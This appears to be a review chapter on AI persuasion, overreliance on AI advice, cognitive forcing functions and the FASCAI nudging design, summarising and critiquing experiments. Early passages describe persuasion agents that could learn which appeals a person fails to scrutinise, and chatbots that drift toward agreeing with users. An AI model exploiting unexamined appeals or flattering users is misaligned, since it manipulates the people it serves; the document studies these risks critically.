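*Leveraging Language Models and Bandit Algorithms* (2024) describes an agent that promotes electric cars and learns which values to mention to each demographic group. Language models played the participants during training. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, similarly trained models to choose among eleven persuasion strategies by testing the strategies on other models. Using simulated participants is much cheaper than recruiting volunteers, but a strategy that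 works on a language model may not work on a person.

### Matching messages to need for cognition

The ELM suggests a simpler kind of tailoring, in which an agent gives detailed arguments to people with a high need for cognition and shortcuts to everyone else. The replications of Cacioppo, Petty and Morris's study make this look unpromising. Kaptein and Eckles also found that personality questionnaires, including one for need for cognition, explained only a small part of the differences in how people responded to appeals.

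Even if the trait does matter, matching helps only when the best message differs between groups. Suppose detailed arguments shift the opinions of people high in need for cognition by 6 points and those of low scorers by 4, while a celebrity shifts both by 3. The trait affects how well arguments work, but they are still the better message for both groups. Now suppose low scorers shift by 3 points with arguments and 4 with the celebrity. If the groups are the same size, perfect matching gives an average shift of (6 + 4)/2 = 5, compared with (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5 if everyone gets arguments. If the questionnaire puts one person in four from each group in the wrong one, matching also averages 4.5.

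Broader trials of personalization with language models have had mixed results. *Sensed but Not Told* cites work in which messages tailored to people's personalities or values did better than generic ones, as well as large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tailored some political messages to the recipient and, in another condition, had people talk with an AI to make them think more about the issue. They found no evidence that either approach was much more persuasive than a single generic message.

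*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) compared how written statements, a standard chatbot and a personalized chatbot affected 266 people's opinions on 50 controversial topics. Their opinions barely changed, though they changed somewhat more with the personalized chatbot. The chatbots' stated positions changed more than the people's did. An agent that adapts to its user may therefore end up agreeing with the user instead of persuading them.

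### What a successful appeal reveals about thinking

Suppose the man with high blood pressure eats less salt whenever the agent mentions heart specialists. Like the actor, the specialists could work as a shortcut, an argument or a reason to look closer. His persuasion profile would be the same in all three cases.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) distinguishes appeals to logic from appeals to emotion and tracks the beliefs behind a person's position through each round of a conversation. This can show which belief changed and what kind of message came before the change. But a message full of statistics counts as logical even if the listener is merely impressed by the numbers, so classifying messages doesn't show whether the listener thought the argument through.

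The updating rule may favour appeals that discourage thought, because it counts an upload or a purchase as a success regardless of how the person decided. An agent could therefore learn which appeals someone fails to examine, even if its designer never intended this.

Kaptein and Eckles suggest measuring need for cognition by how differently a person responds to strong and weak arguments, instead of by questionnaire. An agent could build a profile by recording this difference with and without each appeal. Suppose strong arguments succeed 50% of the time and weak ones 25%, and mentioning an expert raises these rates to 60% and 55%. An agent that tracked only average success would choose to mention the expert, because the average rises from 37.5% to 57.5%. But the gap between strong and weak arguments shrinks from 25 points to 5, which suggests that the person is relying on the expert instead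 of scrutinising the arguments.

Detecting that change reliably in one person would take about 180 messages of each of the four kinds, or more than 700 in all, but users in the email trial received about nine reminders each. Researchers could pool many users' responses to learn how an appeal affects people's thinking in general, but they could rarely learn how it affects a particular person's.

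## Advisers that force people to think before accepting advice

A persuasion profile counts every acceptance as a success. But an adviser that is sometimes wrong serves people well only if they reject its bad advice. People often accept an AI's advice when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to reduce overreliance by making advice harder to accept at a glance.

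### Why explanations had not helped

In the studies that Buçinca and colleagues reviewed, people who received wrong advice with an explanation made worse decisions, on average, than they would have made without AI. Designers had hoped that explanations would prevent this, since a doctor who can see why a program recommends a drug should notice when the reasons are bad.

Dual-process theory suggested that people mostly rely on a general impression of how competent the AI is, because examining every explanation takes effort. An explanation can improve that impression just by being there, in which case it works as a cue in the terms of the elaboration likelihood model (ELM).

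If this is right, a clearer explanation will help little until something makes people read it. Buçinca and colleagues therefore borrowed the cognitive forcing function from medicine, a step at the moment of decision meant to interrupt quick judgment and prompt analysis. Examples include a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis, or a requirement that the doctor first rule out an alternative.

### The meal experiment

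People saw a photo of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. They picked the ingredient to remove and its replacement from lists of about ten each, so a random guess would get the first right 10% of the time and both right 1% of the time.

The AI was simulated, which let the researchers control its mistakes. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and recommended replacing an ingredient that had few. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so an attentive person could catch the error by comparing the list with the photo.

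| Condition | What people saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | Only the photo and the lists of ingredients |
| Explanation | Advice at once, with the carbohydrate saving and flavour match of four replacements |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's stated confidence when it was unsure |
| On demand | The same advice and explanation, but only after clicking a button |
| Update | No advice until they had given an answer, which they could then change |
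| Wait | A message that the AI was processing the image, then the advice after 30 seconds |

Buçinca and colleagues classed the explanation and uncertainty conditions as simple explanations and the last three as forcing. They analysed data from 199 people on an online work platform. Each person answered 12 scored questions in each of two conditions.

The published results cover the questions with wrong advice and all questions together. Since the AI was right three quarters of the time, the result for right advice, R, follows approximately from the other two. For forcing, 57 = 0.75R + 0.25 × 27, so R is about 67. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient to remove:

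| Questions | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's advice wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's advice right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the advice was wrong, forcing people to think first more than tripled the share of right answers and cut the share of choices that followed the AI from 64% to 48%. They still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. When the advice was right, forcing seems to have lowered performance by about 5 percentage points. Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out, and overall performance didn't differ significantly between forcing and simple explanations.

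A designer can use these figures to estimate when forcing is worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, forcing gains 19 points in those cases and loses 5 in the rest, so it helps overall when

19e > 5(1 − e)

or when *e* is above 5/24, about 21%. That assumes the gain and loss would stay the same with a more accurate AI, which nobody has tested. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In medicine, following wrong advice may do far more harm than ignoring right advice, and forcing could then pay off with a much better AI.

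The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is better to make people click, answer first or wait.

### Who benefited and who liked it

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, but the evidence for this trade-off is fairly weak. Trust in the AI averaged 3.91 out of 5 with simple explanations and 3.72 with forcing designs, and willingness to use the system averaged 3.78 and 3.62. Both differences could be due to chance, though people did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. The main evidence is correlational. People who trusted and liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong, but that could be because trusting people follow advice whichever design they use.

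The researchers also split people at the median on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking. When the advice was wrong, forcing people to think raised the share who found the right ingredient to remove from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The share who got both ingredients right rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, and only the high scorers' gain was statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mostly benefits people who already enjoy thinking and might widen the gap between the groups. But a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other doesn't show that the gains differ, and the two groups improved by nearly the same amount at finding the ingredient to remove.

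Surprisingly, with simple explanations, high scorers followed wrong advice about the ingredient to remove 77% of the time, compared with 50% for low scorers, who instead made more mistakes of their own. Enjoying thought did not protect people from a bad recommendation, which does not fit well with the idea that overreliance is just a reluctance to think.

### Weighing the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, that people weigh the effort of checking an AI, perhaps unconsciously, against the benefit of being right. In their view, explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier studies because checking them took about as much work as doing the task alone.

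A little arithmetic shows what follows. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right, *B* the value of a right answer and *c* the effort of checking. If checking always reveals the right answer, accepting the advice is worth pB and checking is worth B − c. Checking therefore pays when

(1 − p)B > c

In the experiments people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and the AI was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted. If the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. With invented values for effort and reward, the formula gives:

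| Situation | Value of a right answer | Effort | Worth of accepting | Worth of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, no path shown | 10 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Hard maze, no path shown | 10 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Hard maze, path highlighted | 10 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Hard maze, path in words | 10 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Hard maze, no path, higher reward | 30 | 5 | 24 | 25 |

Five studies with 731 people mostly fit this pattern. Highlighting the path made no difference in small mazes but reduced overreliance in the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares. Written directions ("left, up, right") did worse than highlighting and no better than the AI's answer alone. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance. In one version the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

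Vasconcelos and colleagues expected highlighting to help in medium-sized mazes too, but it didn't, and they suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough. Such a reason is easy to give afterwards unless researchers measure effort separately. Their last study comes closer to measuring effort by asking how much pay people would give up to see an explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

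### Which results separate the two accounts

Both accounts can explain why forcing people to think first works. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that it makes relying on the AI less worthwhile. For example, someone who has already answered the question saves little effort by copying the AI. The effect of the bonus also fits both accounts, because dual-process theorists, too, expect motivated people to think more.

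The highlighted path is more informative because it reduced overreliance without forcing people to think. If people had taken it as a sign of the adviser's competence and not examined it, overreliance should have stayed the same or risen. The written directions should also have raised overreliance if people had treated them this way, but they did not raise it.

A partial explanation should work better than a full one if the gap forces people to think. But if people care about the effort of checking, a full explanation should work better when it makes checking easier. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), Sander de Jong and colleagues asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared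 with none, but full explanations reduced it more.

That favours the cost account, at least for tasks where people can easily check a full solution. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) looks back on the experiments and adds that people engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to work out the answer, and otherwise relied on the AI. Forcing functions may therefore be least effective for the people who most need protection from bad advice.

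The meal experiment is harder to explain as people weighing the effort of checking advice against the benefit. Comparing a short list with a photo takes seconds, yet most people with simple explanations followed the wrong advice. They may have had little to gain from checking, however, since only the best performer in each batch received a $3 bonus. Researchers could test this by combining forcing with higher stakes. Forcing should then add little if it works by making reliance take more effort, since people would already have a strong reason to check, but it should still help if it works by interrupting a habit.

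### Advisers that ask questions

An adviser can also make people do some of the reasoning themselves by asking a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. The AI gave some of them an explanation and gave others the relevant information as a question. For example, if a sceptic claims that salt is harmless because his father salted everything and lived to 92, an AI might ask, "Does it follow that salt harms nobody?" instead of explaining the flaw.

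People who received questions recognised flawed statements better than those who received explanations or no feedback. This is closer to evidence of how people think than a change of opinion would be, because the task was to judge the reasoning itself. The AI in the experiment was always right, so Danry and colleagues showed that questions can help people use good information, but not that questions help them resist bad advice. A mistaken AI could ask a question that draws attention away from the real flaw. Users can also take a question as a hint that something is wrong, so designers should check that they still accept valid statements.

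Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* recommends having AI ask users questions, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users. *Questions* (2025), by Simon Fischer and colleagues, sorts Socratic questions into types for a "reflection machine" that would question people as they make decisions.

### Learning when to offer which support

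Forcing everyone to think about every piece of advice wastes effort when the advice is good. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) instead trained software to choose which help to offer in each situation. People chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wants to become more flexible. For each question, the software could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation with an explanation only if the person asked for it.

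The software distinguished 64 situations. They combined four topics, such as safety or the person's goal, with four yes-or-no facts: whether the user was high in need for cognition, whether she knew much at the start, whether she had done well on the topic so far, and whether the AI was right. From the answers of 142 people who had received different kinds of support, it estimated which kind worked best in each situation. It scored each kind by

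r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and *d* is 1 if they later answer a test question correctly without help. The designer chooses λ, the weight given to learning. Suppose people given a recommendation with an explanation answer 80% of questions correctly now and 50% later, while people given only an explanation answer 65% correctly now and 60% later. The two options score equally at λ = 0.6. The software should include the recommendation if λ is lower, and give only the explanation and let people reach their own conclusion if λ is higher.

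Two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, then compared the learned rules with fixed kinds of support. Rules optimised for accuracy consistently produced more correct answers. Rules optimised for learning did less well, teaching people more than the accuracy rules did only in the first experiment, and only among those low in need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that none of their four kinds of support teaches reliably. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions* offers a possible fifth kind.

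That 2024 paper tested explanations that contrast the AI's reasoning with the answer a person is likely to give. These contrastive explanations improved people's own skills more than ordinary explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate.

The accuracy result needs a large qualification because the software knew whether the AI was right on each question and could withhold bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A real system can only estimate its own reliability, and it would still give wrong advice when that estimate was high.

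### Tests with language models

Most of this evidence comes from simulated advisers that gave short answers to questions with a known solution. Language models also produce plans and long drafts, which are harder to check. Papers on language models still recommend the earlier remedies. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), for instance, suggests slowing users down at critical points with an extra click or a disclaimer.

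Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on plans and drafts written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In five writing tasks, 214 people reviewed the model's plan and accompanying draft. The researchers planted errors in three of the tasks. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step of the plan. A second group considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

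People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than people who considered what-if questions. According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance". But neither group differed significantly from the control group. People nevertheless thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

A further statistical model in the paper seems to contradict the main result. In this model, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (an odds ratio of 0.45). But the model also reverses the order of all four groups, and it estimates that people were more accurate on tasks with planted errors, when the raw results show they were less accurate. Ghosh and colleagues may have coded accuracy the wrong way round. If so, the model would favour the assumptions questions over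 no questions. As published, the study doesn't establish that either kind of question is better than none.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites a study in which forcing failed. In it, 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that the recommendations caused, particularly among people low in need for cognition, who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking. According to the paper, no known study has tested forcing as a defence against manipulation in longer conversations, where the AI can respond to each doubt as it comes up.

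### Whether forced effort is deliberation

People can reject more bad advice without thinking more carefully about it. They may simply ignore the AI more often, and the meal experiment allows a rough check of this. With wrong advice, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time with simple explanations and 49% of the time with no AI. To reach the 27% seen with forcing, they would have had to ignore the AI on a share *x* of questions, where

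8 + 41x = 27

so x ≈ 0.46. If they had ignored it equally often when it was right, their score over all questions would have been about 0.54 × 56 + 0.46 × 42 ≈ 50%. The actual figure was 57%, so people seem to have kept more of the good advice than of the bad.

Careful thought would produce this selectivity, but so would a quick sense that the AI had overlooked the rice. Bago and De Neys found that many people reach right answers to reasoning problems without deliberating. A delay or a request for a first answer may just give people a chance to act on such an intuition. People also rated the task no harder with forcing than with simple explanations, though such ratings are weak evidence of how they thought.

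Another doubt about the on-demand design is that it could reduce overreliance without getting people to examine any recommendations. Someone who never clicks the button never sees the advice, so they can't be misled by it. In the exercise study, people low in need for cognition rarely asked for help when they had to request it.

Researchers could test for deliberation by varying how easy the error is to spot in the explanation. In one version of the meal task, the AI's list would leave out the rice, and in another it would include the rice with a plausible but false carbohydrate figure. If forcing people to think makes them examine the explanation, it should help much more with the first version. If it helps equally with both, people are probably relying on what they already knew about rice or on a general distrust of the AI.

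Jessica Hullman (2022), writing on a statistics blog, suggests treating the effect of a forcing function as a baseline that more elaborate designs should have to beat, since it shows how much people gain just from paying attention. She expects the harder cases to be those in which people already reason deliberately but let a wrong intuition guide them. In such cases, a 30-second wait may only give someone who is convinced the advice is wrong time to think of another objection.

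Any benefit may also fade. De Jong notes that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session, and that people who see the same prompt every day may learn to answer it without thinking, as they do with security warnings. An employee with hundreds of decisions to make has good reason to learn this quickly. De Jong also worries that people who keep taking the prompts seriously may come to reflect only when the software tells them to.

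## An adviser that chooses which kind of thinking to prompt

In 2024, Buçinca and colleagues trained software that chose what help to give people. In *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging*, Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues (2023) propose software that also chooses when to show people a recommendation, to prompt fast or slow thinking about it. They call the design FASCAI, for Fast and Slow Collaborative AI. Its nudging controller decides how the AI and the person will work together on each problem.

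### Three ways to time a recommendation

Suppose the man with high blood pressure takes a daily tablet, and his doctor has to decide whether to raise the dose. An AI recommends raising it. The controller can present this recommendation in three ways:

| Nudge | What happens | What it is meant to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | The doctor sees the recommendation before she has formed a view, then decides | Quick acceptance, because the recommendation anchors her judgment |
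| System 2 | The doctor decides, then sees the recommendation and can change her mind | Careful comparison of the two answers |
| Metacognitive | The doctor decides, then learns how confident the AI is and how well it has done before, and chooses whether to see its recommendation | Thought about how sure she is and whether she needs help |

Ganapini and colleagues describe an everyday metacognitive nudge in which a phone asks its owner whether to set a reminder, making her consider whether she would remember without one.

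Most advisers already work like the System 1 nudge, since they show their advice straight away. The System 2 nudge matches the "update" condition of the 2021 meal experiment. The metacognitive nudge resembles that experiment's on-demand condition, except that the doctor has to commit to an answer before she can ask for help.

The System 2 nudge depends on disagreement, since Ganapini and colleagues base it partly on Pennycook's three-stage model. If the doctor and the AI agree, she has no conflict to make her think harder. Suppose the doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. On yes-or-no decisions they will agree in

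0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

of cases, and in about a tenth of those (0.06/0.62) both will be wrong. The nudge gives her no reason to think again about these shared mistakes, and the AI's agreement may make her more confident in them. They would be more common still if doctors and AI systems find the same cases hard.

### The allocation table

The controller can also leave the decision entirely to the AI or entirely to the person. It chooses among the five options by looking at how confident the AI is in this recommendation, and at whether the AI or the person has done better on similar problems:

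| AI's confidence | AI has done better | Person has done better |
|---|---|---|
| Low | System 2 nudge | Person decides alone |
| Medium | System 1 nudge | Metacognitive nudge |
| High | AI decides alone | System 2 nudge |

Suppose the AI has been right in 85% of similar cases and the doctor in 80%. If the AI has low confidence that the dose should be raised, the doctor decides first and then sees the AI's recommendation. At medium confidence, she sees "raise the dose" before she has thought about it. At high confidence, the AI raises the dose itself and she cannot intervene.

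Suppose a doctor has been right in 90% of similar cases. If the AI's confidence is low, she never sees its recommendation. If its confidence is medium, she makes her own decision first and can then ask for the recommendation. If its confidence is high, she still decides first, but the AI then shows her the recommendation automatically.

In both columns, the person has less control as the AI's confidence rises. But the table doesn't account for the size of the difference in past performance. If the doctor's record improves from 84% to 86%, a highly confident AI goes from changing the dose itself to waiting for her decision.

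Keeping that record up to date is also difficult. After a System 1 nudge, the doctor's decision partly reflects the AI's advice, so it's a poor measure of her own ability. When the AI decides alone, she makes no decision, so the controller can't detect any improvement. One remedy would be to ask her to decide first in a random sample of cases, regardless of the table's recommendation.

### Where the text and the table disagree

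Ganapini and colleagues write that FASCAI will use System 1 nudges when the AI is highly confident and has the better record. In their table, the AI instead decides alone in that situation and uses the System 1 nudge at medium confidence. A later passage matches the table. When the AI is highly confident and has the better record, the doctor would therefore make the final decision under the first description but not under the table.

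The two versions may come from different assumptions about risk. Ganapini and colleagues suggest that designers could rule out decisions by the AI alone when the stakes are high, and a System 1 nudge would be an obvious replacement. However, they don't use this to explain the difference, and it wouldn't explain why the text has no option for medium confidence when the AI has the better record.

The table also fits awkwardly with the values it is supposed to serve, which are good decisions, human learning and human agency. Ganapini and colleagues want people to control their decisions as much as possible, yet one cell in six gives them no control. They argue that people can still learn by watching the AI, but they don't test this.

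### How other values would change the table

Designers are supposed to adjust the table to their own priorities, which might include speed, safety or privacy. Ganapini and colleagues fill in only one version, but their reasoning suggests how others might look:

| Situation | If speed matters most | If learning matters most | If agency matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better, medium confidence | System 1 nudge | System 2 nudge | Metacognitive nudge |
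| AI better, high confidence | AI decides alone | System 2 nudge | System 2 nudge |
| Person better, medium confidence | System 1 nudge | Metacognitive nudge | Metacognitive nudge |
| Person better, high confidence | System 1 nudge | System 2 nudge | Metacognitive nudge |

Naming a priority doesn't settle how much accuracy to give up for it. Suppose a doctor has 20 minutes. With advice shown first she takes 20 seconds per case and gets 80% right, which makes 48 right decisions and 12 wrong ones. If she decides first, she takes 30 seconds per case and gets 85% right, which makes 34 right and 6 wrong. Let a right decision be worth 1 and a wrong one cost *k*. The two methods are equally good when

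48 − 12k = 34 − 6k

so k ≈ 2.3. If a mistake does more harm than that, she should decide first, even though she will see 20 fewer patients.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, studied this trade-off by asking people to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. In their second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with a timer to hurry them. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation first were faster than the other groups but accepted more of its mistakes. The researchers did not find this pattern without time pressure.

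More time can also reverse which order works better. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors. They read seven documents about a company that had contaminated the water supply, and wrote an essay on whether to accept its offer of a settlement. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot at different stages. The essays earned points for valid arguments and for citing and evaluating sources, and lost points for errors:

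| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it late, but not significantly better than those without it. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. Each difference between the 30-minute groups could be due to chance, but the overall effect of time on the value of early access was clearly significant.

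People with 30 minutes and no chatbot also remembered more of the documents, scoring 2.99 out of 7 on recall, compared with 2.03 for those who had the chatbot throughout. This gives a designer who values learning some reason to let people start alone. But "learning" in FASCAI refers to becoming a better decision-maker, which is different from remembering documents.

### Whether early advice works as an anchor

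The System 1 nudge works only if early advice pulls people's judgments towards it. *First Impressions* (2026) provides fairly direct evidence from online shopping that it does. AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when the summaries came first and when they were negative. When people had already read other customers' reviews, the summary often didn't change their opinion at all.

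*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology experts moved from their own assessment towards an AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignored the advice) to 1 (adopted it completely). The average was 0.51, so an expert who had estimated 20% and saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically settle on about 30%. Experts moved further towards the AI's assessment under time pressure.

Averaging two reasonable estimates often improves on both, so moving halfway towards an adviser isn't necessarily a bias. To show that anchoring causes the shift, researchers would have to give some people the advice before they make their own judgment and give others the same advice afterwards. If anchoring is the cause, the advice should influence people more when it comes first.

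Studies comparing the two orders have not consistently found a difference in accuracy. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) review earlier work, including a study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues that found no significant difference. They also describe studies in which radiologists who decided first used the AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate. The System 2 nudge, which FASCAI uses for experts whenever the AI is highly confident, could therefore lead them to make less use of good advice.

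In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues compared teams that saw an AI's answer before discussing a puzzle with teams that discussed it first. They gave 46 students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on 13 of them. Some students worked alone with the AI and others in teams of four. Teams that saw the AI's answer first got 79% of their final answers right, compared with 75% for teams that discussed the puzzle first. Students working alone with the AI got 69%.

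The gap between the two kinds of team was less than one puzzle out of 19, and there were only six teams (or seven, judging by the statistical tests). The teams that saw the AI first had also started out ahead, 58% to 50%. More importantly for FASCAI, nobody received a System 1 nudge. Every student answered each puzzle alone before seeing anything else, and "AI first" meant only that the team saw the AI before the discussion.

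### Reflective people and early advice

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, found that people who tend to go with their first answer followed early advice less than others did. If early advice works by engaging fast thinking, they should have followed it more. The 202 participants predicted whether patients had diabetes from six facts, such as age and blood glucose. Some had no help. Others saw the AI's recommendation and confidence immediately, its recommendation after their own first decision, or only the two facts that had most influenced the AI. The AI was right 87% of the time.

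Li and colleagues built a mathematical model of how advice changes a decision. In the model, a person multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "diabetes" if the total is above zero. Immediate advice shifts every weight by the AI's confidence, *c*, times the person's susceptibility to advice, δ. (The model allows a different δ for each fact, but one value is enough to show how it works.) If *S* is the sum of the patient's facts, each scaled from 0 to 1, a recommendation of "diabetes" changes the total by

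c × δ × S

Suppose someone's total is −0.4, so she would have answered "no diabetes". With δ = 0.4 and S = 1.3, a recommendation made with 90% confidence adds 0.9 × 0.4 × 1.3 ≈ 0.47. Her total becomes 0.07, and she changes her answer. At 60% confidence the advice adds only 0.31, so her total is still negative (−0.09) and she keeps her original answer.

Li and colleagues estimated each person's susceptibility to the AI's advice and compared it with their score on the Cognitive Reflection Test. When the advice came immediately, it influenced people who got all three problems right significantly more than people who got none right. When people decided before seeing the advice, the high scorers were again more influenced if the AI agreed with them, but the groups didn't differ significantly if it disagreed.

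Li and colleagues suggest that the high scorers thought harder and noticed that the AI was good. Since the experiment gave no running feedback on the AI's performance, they would have had to judge this by comparing its advice with their own reasoning. If so, showing advice at once prompted some people to evaluate the adviser, whereas FASCAI intends it to prompt quick acceptance. The evidence is limited, because the groups of about 50 had to be split by test score and the test partly measures skill with numbers. But it fits the meal experiment, where people who enjoyed thinking followed wrong advice more often than others when they saw it immediately.

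### Answering before asking for help

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports the most favourable test of the System 2 nudge so far. In the study, 130 people were given the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another that has no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, though most people think it makes no difference.

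One group had no help. A second could click on up to three prepared questions to ChatGPT for each problem. A third could do the same, but only after a chance to answer alone, which almost everyone in that group took.

| Group | People | Right answers | Questions opened per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 33.0% | – |
| AI available at once | 41 | 48.8% | 0.63 |
| Answer first, then AI | 39 | 66.7% | 1.33 |

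The third group's first answers were right 38.5% of the time, and their scores rose by 28 percentage points once they could use ChatGPT. In Bago and De Neys's experiments, people who answered similar puzzles twice without any help gained at most 7 points, so a second attempt alone probably can't explain the improvement.

Hussein Keke and colleagues conclude that answering first moved people from System 1 to System 2, but their figures also fit a simpler explanation. The third group may have read ChatGPT's answers no more carefully than the second group did, and simply read more of them. The answers were always right, and the third group opened about twice as many. Compared with the group that had no help, the second group gained 15.8 points and opened answers to 0.63 questions per person, which is about 25 points per question opened. The third group gained 33.7 points and opened answers to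 1.33 questions per person, which is also about 25 points per question.

People who struggled with a problem may have asked for more help because they reflected and realised they were unsure. Hussein Keke and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how people thought. They could learn more by making some of ChatGPT's answers wrong. People should accept fewer of the wrong answers if they are thinking carefully, and more if they are just consulting ChatGPT more often.

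The experiment is also closer to FASCAI's metacognitive nudge than to its System 2 nudge, because people chose whether to see the AI's answers. It suggests that committing to an answer makes people more willing to seek help.

### Whether people know when they need help

The metacognitive nudge works only if people can tell when they are likely to be wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people act on their confidence. Across 206 disagreements between 27 participants and an AI, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. For example, someone with a 50% chance of switching at a confidence of 3 would have a 37% chance at 4 and a 25% chance at 5.

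But confidence is a good guide only if it tracks accuracy. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), people with AI help did better on logic questions from a law school admission test but overestimated how well they had done. Zhi and colleagues similarly found that groups with different essay scores gave almost the same ratings of their own critical thinking.

FASCAI uses the metacognitive nudge only for people who have outperformed the AI, on the assumption that experts judge themselves reliably. It might be better to test directly how well people judge themselves. *Beyond Awareness* (2025) presents ways to identify people whose confidence matches their accuracy, and a controller could use the nudge only with them.

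Even a well-calibrated doctor may have little reason to accept the offer. She learns that the AI is only moderately confident and that it has done worse than she has in this cell of the table. She could sensibly decline without reflecting on the patient. Researchers could test whether the offer prompts reflection by checking whether doctors ask for help more often on the cases they got wrong.

Another option, which FASCAI leaves out, is to show evidence without recommending anything. Le and colleagues tested this with people who had to judge whether a house's price was low, medium or high. The software showed how strongly each feature supported or counted against each price range, using the formula

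weight of evidence = log [P(feature | price range) / P(feature | other ranges)]

If 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction but only 15% of other houses do, the ratio is 4 and the weight is log 4 ≈ 1.4 in favour of a high price. People who saw the evidence for all three ranges made better decisions and relied less on wrong predictions than people who saw a recommendation with the evidence for it, but they missed slightly more of the AI's correct predictions. A controller could use this option when the AI has useful information but low confidence in its conclusion.

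### Which of the seven questions have answers

Ganapini and colleagues ended their paper with seven research questions and reported no experiment. Their group's later publications still describe the idea as a design. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Rossi, 2024) presents it as something the theory can help to build, and *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests only of a related system, SOFAI, which chooses between fast and slow software instead of prompting people. On a route-finding task across a grid, SOFAI incurred smaller penalties than the slow software alone and took less than half the time. But a controller has to guess a doctor's confidence and speed, which it can measure directly in a program.

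Other researchers' experiments answer some of the questions in part:

| Question | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Does AI advice anchor people? | Sometimes, especially when it comes first or people are in a hurry |
| 2. Is the effect as strong as with human advice? | Unknown, since these experiments did not compare the same advice from a person |
| 3. Do people accept AI nudges? | They often follow them, but radiologists who decided first made less use of good advice |
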